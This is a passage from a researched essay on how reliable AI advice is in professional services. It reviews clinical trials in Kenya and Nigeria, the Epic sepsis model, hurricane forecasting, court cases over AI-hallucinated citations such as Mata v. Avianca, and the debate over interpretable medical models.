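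J. J. Prescott, one of the researchers, told Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool". This is right about the average quality of the work, but a lawyer can lose far more by filing an invented case with a court than they gain from a slightly clearer memo.

### Which errors a human check catches

The physicians and law students gained more from AI than the Oxford participants did, but expertise only partly explains why. CORA received each question with all its facts written down, so the physicians could not leave any out the way the Oxford participants did. To separate the effects of expertise and task, researchers would have to give doctors and laypeople the same scenarios and let both groups describe the symptoms themselves.

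People seem to catch an error most easily when it conflicts with something they know or have in front of them. One Oxford participant noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered the conversation to the right conclusion. The legal trial produced only mixed evidence that AI made the students' work more accurate. The exception was o1-preview on a task about a single document, a legal complaint that the students had received. A student can check a statement about a complaint by rereading it, but to check one about case law, the student has to find and read the case.

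A question that the AI fails to ask is much harder to notice. The participant whom GPT-4o told to lie down in a dark room could not have known from the reply that it mattered how quickly the symptoms began. A doctor reading the same conversation would probably have seen what was missing. Some people judge the advice by its tone instead, like the participant who explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

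Even professionals have difficulty spotting when a real source does not support the claim. Checking that a source exists would not have helped CORA's users, because the passages came from genuine guidelines and a textbook. The physicians had to read and rate each passage before they could change their answer, which is more checking than physicians are likely to do in a busy clinic. Nearly all the bad citations in the test of Colombian law were also to real sources that did not support the claim.

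The 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview remained after whatever checking the students did. Nobody reported how many others the students had found and removed, so the trial does not show what share of errors law students catch when they check. Experienced lawyers might also recognise false cases more readily than students do.

People checking AI advice can also replace good work with worse. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a later randomised study of about 100 law students. Students who used AI to summarise legal materials did better work, and they kept an advantage when they then wrote an analysis without it. But when all the students used AI to revise their memos, it often improved the weaker drafts and sometimes made the stronger ones worse. Those students could compare the revision with their own draft, and CORA's users had already committed to an answer. A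 doctor or lawyer who reads the model's answer first has no record of what they would have concluded alone, and may well catch fewer errors than these experiments suggest.

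## Trials and measurements in working services

The physicians, patients and law students in these experiments worked on written cases, but many businesses already use AI in their daily work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used it between December 2025 and May 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, says the latest Census figure is about a quarter. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts the data from October, when 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. The share of firms using AI therefore understates how many people work with or near it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year and that these firms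 employed 32% of workers.

Surveys of managers give higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one part of their organisation. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of the respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Gallup found in August 2026 that 16% of American employees used AI daily and 53% used it at least a few times a year.

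None of this is good evidence that the advice is robust. Since November 2025 the Census Bureau has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a bakery that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a lender that uses one to assess applicants. Firms also adopt tools before they see a benefit. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis similarly found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later results in their industries, according to TechInformed.

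A firm can also keep a tool whose errors it never notices. If a medical assistant gives dangerous advice once in 5,000 consultations, a clinic with 20 consultations a day will get such advice about once a year, and may not connect the harm with the software. Detecting the harm requires comparing patients whose clinicians have the assistant with patients whose clinicians do not.

### AI Consult in Nairobi: fewer errors in the notes

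Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has made this comparison twice. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors. In 2019–2020 Penda added written decision rules for some common conditions to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%. Penda was running other quality programmes at the time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rules, but it is a better result than most expert systems achieved in use. Like other expert systems, the rules were narrow in scope, covering only a few of the problems that patients brought to the clinics.

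Penda built AI Consult to cover the rest. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes and local guidelines to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can ignore its advice.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, though the two groups they list add up to 39,579. To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes from only 5,666 of these visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In the main results, which leave out visits from the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

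The tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Together with the percentages, this implies that the physicians found diagnostic errors in roughly 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in roughly 57% without it and 49% with it. If these judgements are right, the benefit is large, but many errors remained.

When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was low, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The physicians also saw only the notes, which AI Consult had prompted clinicians to make longer, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did, perhaps because language models tend to rate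 notes more favourably when another model has already checked them.

Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap, and only about 39% of patients answered.

The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its clinicians. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians left red alerts unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group, where AI Consult ran silently in the background. The extra care made the typical visit last 16 minutes instead of 13. OpenAI funded the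 study and employed several of its authors, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

### The trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran such a trial at Penda from April to July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. They enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians judged each reported failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

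Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, so the raw odds ratio is (102/4,591)/(94/4,560), or 1.08, which means the odds were slightly higher with AI Consult. But Agweyu and colleagues report an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means the odds were about 23% lower with it.

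The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups did not visit the same clinics in the same proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of the others. Another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
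| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures are common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in the trial compares patients within clinics and also allows for differences between clinicians. Comparing within clinics is reasonable because the software cannot have affected which clinic a patient chose. The estimate favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics.

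Even so, the trial does not establish a benefit. The 95% interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, which is compatible with anything from a large reduction in failures to a small increase. Agweyu and colleagues had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began, and kept the habits they learned from using it.

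Clinicians with AI Consult again wrote better notes. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that these clinicians had 1.74 times the control group's odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. But they prescribed antibiotics correctly about as often as the control group.

Agweyu and colleagues describe the assistance as safe because reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths in the trial to it. With no attributed cases among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,600 on the rate of serious harm. Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would allow about 250 such events a year. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and estimate that detecting a modest effect on hospitalisations and deaths would take more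 than 100,000 patients. They also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a missed warning would matter most.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs, which AI Consult produces when it detects a serious problem in the clinician's plan. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 11 in the worst category. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision unjustified 71.6% of the time. Most of the advice was sound, so clinicians evidently neglected good advice more often than they followed bad advice, as did the physicians who used CORA. An infant's death in the 2025 study shows how serious this can be. AI Consult had recommended oxygen in several red alerts,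 but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared in 2026. A newer model might give better advice, but that would not help much if clinicians still acted on so little of it.

### Physicians who examined the same patients

Both Kenyan studies found better notes without a clear improvement in patients' health. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested whether better notes mean better care. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model, and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the physician compared the two plans without being told which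 was the revised one. (The analysis of these ratings uses about 450 patients, because a software error had fixed the order of the plans in the first few weeks.)

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after getting the model's advice, and said after 95% of consultations that it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered this by 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Missing medicines fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

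Three academic doctors then read the notes for 59 of the patients. By their ratings, the revisions reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had examined these patients, the drop was only 4 points, which could again be due to chance. The 59 were not typical, because Abaluck and colleagues had selected cases with serious errors or large changes. Much of the disagreement was about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the extra treatment more highly. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the physicians on site had met the patients and may have judged better what would work for them.

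Laboratory tests provided an objective check. The model's advice led to 30 fewer tests for malaria, 27 more for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections. Only one of the added anaemia tests and one of the added urine tests found the disease. The advice did not significantly improve the match between patients' diseases and their treatment. In one case, the model's advice was to confirm malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker removed the test and kept the drug, and the patient had malaria.

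The health workers also filtered the advice poorly. The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have taken it further away. The health workers adopted 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones. These figures depend on GPT-5's classification of the suggestions and on the physician's plan, which is an imperfect standard. Even so, a hospital that relies on staff to catch bad advice should measure whether they do.

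These results give good reason to discount the error reductions in Nairobi, which were also judged by doctors who read notes without seeing patients. They do not show that the reductions were not real, because Penda had better-trained clinicians, a different tool and seven weeks of coaching. Abaluck and colleagues do not name the model that gave the advice, so the comparison with newer models is also uncertain.

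### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals can adopt a predictor widely before anyone outside the company that sells it has measured how well it works. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic patient records, sold a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

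In pairs of one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic reported 76% to 83% in its own documents, and chance would give 50%. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of the other patients. About 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, so the model would detect 22 of these, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms. This means 12% of its alerts would be correct. A hospital could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but this would add false alarms and would not improve how well the model ranks patients by risk.

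The Epic model used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, rather than a neural network. Anyone with the weights could have traced a score by hand, but Epic kept the details proprietary. The case is therefore evidence about secrecy and weak outside testing, not about the opacity of neural networks. Distribution shift probably contributed, since Epic had developed the model on patients from other hospitals several years earlier. A neural network bought on the basis of its maker's figures carries the same risk.

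### Hurricane forecasts and fast feedback

Hurricane forecasters have good evidence for trusting an opaque network. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools. That model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well. Human forecasters still decide what the centre tells the public.

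The forecasters can judge how far to trust the network without following its reasoning. Five days after a forecast, they can measure how many miles it was off and compare it with other models' forecasts of the same storm. If a new version does worse, they may notice within the season. They can also learn the network's strengths and weaknesses, which the health workers in Kano could not do because nobody told them which suggestions had been wrong.

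Part of weather forecasting's advantage is that predictions don't affect a storm's path, whereas medical advice can change a patient's outcome. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been correct or a false alarm. Researchers need a control group to learn whether such alerts help, which makes feedback slow and expensive.

Outcomes in primary care are also a poor measure of the quality of advice, because most patients recover anyway. The physicians who reviewed Penda's notes found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Bad treatment may even make patients less likely to go elsewhere. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received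 only appropriate ones. A company that tuned its adviser to keep patients from going elsewhere could make prescribing worse.

Even for storms, fast feedback is much better for measuring typical accuracy than for ruling out a rare failure, which is one reason to keep forecasters in charge. The centre issues a forecast every six hours, so a storm that lasts eight days yields about 32 forecasts, but an error in the network's prediction of the winds steering the storm may make many of them wrong together. If twenty storms pass without a disastrous error, the upper bound on the chance of one is still 14% per storm.

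Professional services can copy some of this. A clinic can score advice about malaria against a test result within the hour, and a law firm can check a filing deadline against the court's rules the same day, although it may wait years to learn whether an argument succeeds on appeal. Penda ran AI Consult silently for half of its clinicians. When a provider releases a new model, a hospital could similarly run it in the background for a few weeks and compare its alerts with laboratory results before any clinician acts on them.

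## Court records and incident reports

Even the Nairobi trial that followed patients was too small to detect rare harms. Court judgments and incident reports describe failures that somebody noticed, so they can include errors that a trial would probably miss. Some quote the exact words the user typed. The best-documented failures are in legal work, because opposing lawyers check citations and judges publish their reasons.

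### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was a kind of search engine.

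*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), by the judge, P. Kevin Castel, sets out the prompts. Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy suspends the time limit. It replied that the answer depended on the country where the lawsuit was filed, then stated that bankruptcy does suspend the limit, but cited no cases. Without asking whether any court had ever ruled this way, Schwartz asked for supporting case law, then specific holdings, then more cases, and ChatGPT produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. Each request assumed that such a ruling existed, much like the false-premise questions that researchers later put to legal research tools.

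Six of the decisions in his brief were invented. They had plausible names, docket numbers and references to real law reports, and some named real judges. But anyone who read *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* closely would have become suspicious, because it starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about being refused a seat on a flight. *Petersen v. Iran Air* cites itself as a precedent. *Varghese* also cites several real decisions by their correct names, but they do not support its argument, so searching only for the names would not have exposed the error.

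Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations in Schwartz's brief and, two weeks after it was filed, submitted a reply listing seven decisions they could not find. The court could not find several of them either, and ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without success, but the firm filed ChatGPT's excerpts and attributed them to an "online database". He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The colleague who signed the brief had checked it only for style.

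Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's reply. The penalty therefore reflects their concealment at least as much as ChatGPT's errors. The case also involved an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI has since replaced many times.

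### Charlotin's database

*Mata* was the first widely known case of its kind, but the database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists a few earlier ones. In one, an appeal in Western Australia in May 2023, a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, and the court thought he might have had help from a program such as ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar who teaches in Paris, started the database in 2025 because he could find little data on how often such cases occurred.

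Charlotin lists a decision if it discusses the use of AI more than in passing and the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He uses his judgement to make some exceptions for decisions in which nobody confirmed that a party had used AI. He does not try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

The entries distinguish fabricated sources, which do not exist; false quotations, which attribute words to a source that does not contain them; and misrepresentations, which cite a real source that does not support the claim. For *Mata*, Charlotin counts ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

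Most entries involve fabricated citations, but fabrication may not be the most common error. In the Colombian test, nearly all the bad citations were to real sources. That test used newer models and a different kind of question, but the contrast suggests that courts mostly catch the errors that are easiest to check.

The database has grown quickly. It listed 116 cases on May 25, 2025 (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 1,455 on May 17, 2026. The software vendor Vaquill found 2,184 in the October 10 version, 1,492 of them from the United States, and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, gives a total of 2,334 in late November.

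New cases nevertheless seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to November 23. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This is plausible, but some of the decline may disappear as he finds more cases. The database gained 879 cases between May 17 and November 23. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, courts decided only about 700 of the listed cases in that period, so nearly 200 of the additions must have been older decisions. Just 59 late additions would raise the third quarter's figure to the second quarter's current one. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, and late additions may not explain all of this much steeper fall.

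### Which lawyers and which tools

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to examine 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. She identified 129 firms and government offices, of which 90% were lawyers practising alone (65) or firms with 2 to 25 lawyers (51).

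Small firms may be more at risk, because they have fewer people to check a brief and, like Schwartz's firm, may not pay for full research databases. But Pfefferkorn also points out that small and solo practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if every lawyer were equally careful. One lawyer was responsible for four of the 114 cases, all within 30 days. Large firms make the same mistake. In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most expensive law firms in the world, apologised to a bankruptcy court for citing cases made up by AI. The firm already had AI policies, training and oversight, according to Letts in *AI will hallucinate*.

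Only 34 of the 114 cases named the software. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five and LexisNexis's tools in three, and some cases named more than one. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that chatbots were the most common source. The tools in the other 80 cases are unknown, so ChatGPT's share of all 114 could be anywhere from 16% to 86%.

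We cannot rank the tools by accuracy from these figures. If ten times as many lawyers use ChatGPT as use an equally accurate rival, ChatGPT will appear in about ten times as many cases. But the cases involving Westlaw and LexisNexis do show that even paid specialist products with retrieval can produce false citations, as Magesh and colleagues had already found in their tests.

Pfefferkorn left out people who represent themselves, who accounted for another 160 American cases. In the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% of the entries concern people or companies without a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not establish how often each group makes such errors. The figures do show that litigants without a lawyer are exposed when nobody with legal training reads their documents before a judge does.

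### False citations from prosecutors

In September 2025, a Georgia trial judge issued an order containing at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point they were cited for. The order concerned a request for a new trial by Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder. Land (2026), writing for the state's supreme court in *Payne v. State*, explains that an assistant district attorney had used AI to draft both the brief opposing Payne's request and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and had not checked the citations.

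According to Law & Crime, the prosecutor's proposed order was 37 pages long and the one the judge signed was 33, so somebody had revised the draft without removing the false citations. At oral argument before the state's supreme court in March 2026, the chief justice asked about them the prosecutor, who denied knowing of any. She later identified twelve more bad citations in her filings to the trial court and withdrew nine authorities from her brief to the supreme court.

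In May the supreme court barred her from appearing before it for six months and ordered extra training. It also vacated the trial judge's order and told the judge to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had drafted. The court did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial, so the other side's error left her waiting longer for an answer.

In England, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) has cited non-existent authorities in at least two cases. In the first, it was opposing two appeals against extradition to Romania. The Law Gazette reports that two false citations in a CPS document reappeared in a later document by junior counsel. The CPS accepted that AI may have been the immediate source but said that "the operative cause was human error in the failure to verify", according to Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court*. Lawyers do have a duty to verify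 what they cite, but this failure is also a reason to doubt that human review makes an unreliable tool safe. The errors came to light before the hearing and did not affect the result.

The second case concerned a decision in April 2026 to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor's written record referred three times to a 2024 decision, *R v J*, which does not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The boy's lawyers replied that *R v JTB* did not contain the principles she had cited. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference, because it had found nothing wrong with the principles the boy's lawyers disputed.

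According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the Guardian understood that the case came from an AI summary in an internet search, but the judgment does not mention AI. The false citation stayed in an internal file for almost six months. The boy's lawyers could find it only because he had challenged the decision and the CPS had to disclose the record. Otherwise, probably nobody outside the CPS would have seen it.

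### Advice to customers, clients and patients

Outside the courts, people who receive bad advice rarely have an opponent checking it for mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt learned that a chatbot's advice was wrong when the airline refused to pay. Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the site, passengers could not apply after travelling.

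Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The claim would have been much harder to prove if Moffatt had not kept a screenshot.

People often cite the Air Canada case as an example of AI hallucination, but the tribunal noted that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. It may have been a language model or a set of scripted replies that somebody had written wrongly or failed to update. The decision is therefore weak evidence about neural networks, though it is good evidence about who is liable for automated advice. MiDAS's fraud findings, which came from written rules, did far more damage than the chatbot's error.

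In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, for which it charged about A$440,000. The report reviewed an automated system that penalises people on welfare benefits. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used GPT-4o.

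The department said that the recommendations had not changed. That is reassuring only if they never depended on the false sources, and a client who pays for references may reasonably expect them to support the conclusions. An outside expert who knew the literature spotted the errors after Deloitte and the department had both missed them. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, describes the same problem in a report from a rival consultancy.

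*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in a medical journal by the physicians Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, is one of the clearest accounts of physical harm. It describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and became increasingly paranoid. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

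The physicians never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an old version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true answer to a badly specified question. Many users in the Oxford experiment also left out important facts. But without the conversation, nobody can tell whether ChatGPT recommended that he eat bromide or he drew that conclusion himself.

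### Who bears the cost

Courts usually hold whoever files a document responsible for its errors, whichever tool produced them, because lawyers have a professional duty to check citations. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. People without lawyers can lose more. Eight days before the *Mata* ruling, a Maine court dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay the other side's legal fees.

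A penalty often does not cover all the harm an error causes. Avianca's lawyers had to search for decisions that did not exist, Georgia's supreme court had to delay Payne's appeal to investigate the citations, and the man with bromide poisoning spent three weeks in hospital. None of these records shows an AI developer paying anything. A business that gives customers AI advice should therefore expect to pay for errors itself, as Air Canada did, unless its contract with the supplier provides otherwise.

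### Why a count of cases is not an error rate

How many cases appear in a database depends on much more than how often the software is wrong:

> cases listed = filings prepared with AI × share with a false citation × share noticed × share that a researcher finds in a court decision

Suppose people file 100,000 documents prepared with AI in one year and 2% contain a false citation. If opponents or judges notice half of these, and a fifth of those end up in a decision that Charlotin finds, the database gains 200 cases. The next year, the number of documents triples and the error rate falls to 1%. If the other proportions stay the same, the database gains 300 cases, even though the error rate has halved.

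The count can also fall without models becoming more accurate. If models stop inventing cases but misrepresent real ones as often as they used to invent them, opponents might notice only a quarter of the errors instead of half. With everything else as in the first year, the database would gain 100 cases. Either change could be affecting the figures for 2026, so neither the database's rapid growth nor its recent decline measures accuracy.

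Nobody has a good estimate of how many filings people prepare with AI, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". Lee told the Guardian that the known British cases may be a small part of the total, because many lower courts do not publish their decisions. Both could be right, since there may be several times as many cases as are known, and they could still be a small share of all filings.

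The number of known cases depends on the definition. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. Lee's 100 entries cover the whole United Kingdom over a longer period and include suspected and disputed errors. Some entries may concern the same judgment.

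General incident databases add further uncertainty, because they often summarise other people's reports. The AI Incident Database uses appropriately cautious wording for the extradition case, in which the CPS "reportedly" filed two false authorities that "likely" came from AI. The OECD's monitor labels the summary in its entry on *Payne*, *Georgia Prosecutor Disciplined for Submitting AI-Generated Fake Legal Citations* (2026), as AI-generated. Anyone relying on such an entry should first read the judgment behind it.

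Researchers can measure an error rate when they can check a whole body of documents instead of waiting for complaints. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers from four large collections, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were hallucinated in 2025 alone. Since the 111 million also include references from other years, the rate for 2025 must be higher than 146,932 in 111 million, or about one in 755. The audit looked for references that do not exist, so it would not have caught real papers cited for something they do not say.

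A court system could draw 1,000 filings at random, look up every citation, and have lawyers read a sample of the cases that exist to see whether they support the argument. This would give an estimate of the share of filings with false citations, including citations that no opponent had noticed. To find the rate for filings prepared with AI, the court would also have to require people to disclose when they had used it, and some would not comply.

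## The dispute over whether an adviser must be able to explain itself

Researchers disagree about whether the users of an opaque adviser need to know how it produced its advice. Some hold that nobody should use a model that people cannot understand when a wrong decision could seriously harm someone. Others reply that doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody fully understands, and that good test results are enough. Much of the argument goes back to a 1990s study of pneumonia.

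### The model that treated asthma as protection

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the network rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

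The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept them alive.

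The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the patients who had asthma. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what other such patterns might need correcting. They chose logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues tried to get the accuracy without the opacity. Their model gives each patient a score:

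> score = *b* + the sum of *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + the sum of *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *b* is a constant, each *x* is a fact about the patient, each *f*ⱼ is a curve the program learns for one fact, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a pair of facts. Age, for example, contributes −0.25 below 50 and about 0.35 from 85 up. The model for pneumonia used 46 facts and 10 pairs of facts, so a doctor could inspect all of it in 56 graphs. On records of 14,199 patients, it ranked pairs of patients correctly 85.7% of the time, against 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. In the 1990s the neural network had beaten logistic regression by about two points on this dataset, so the readable model roughly matched it. The result does not show that a readable model could have closed the nine-point gap on the other dataset.

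The new model learned the asthma pattern too, but an expert could delete that graph or redraw it. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but the graphs are not enough to confirm this, so someone would have to investigate before editing them.

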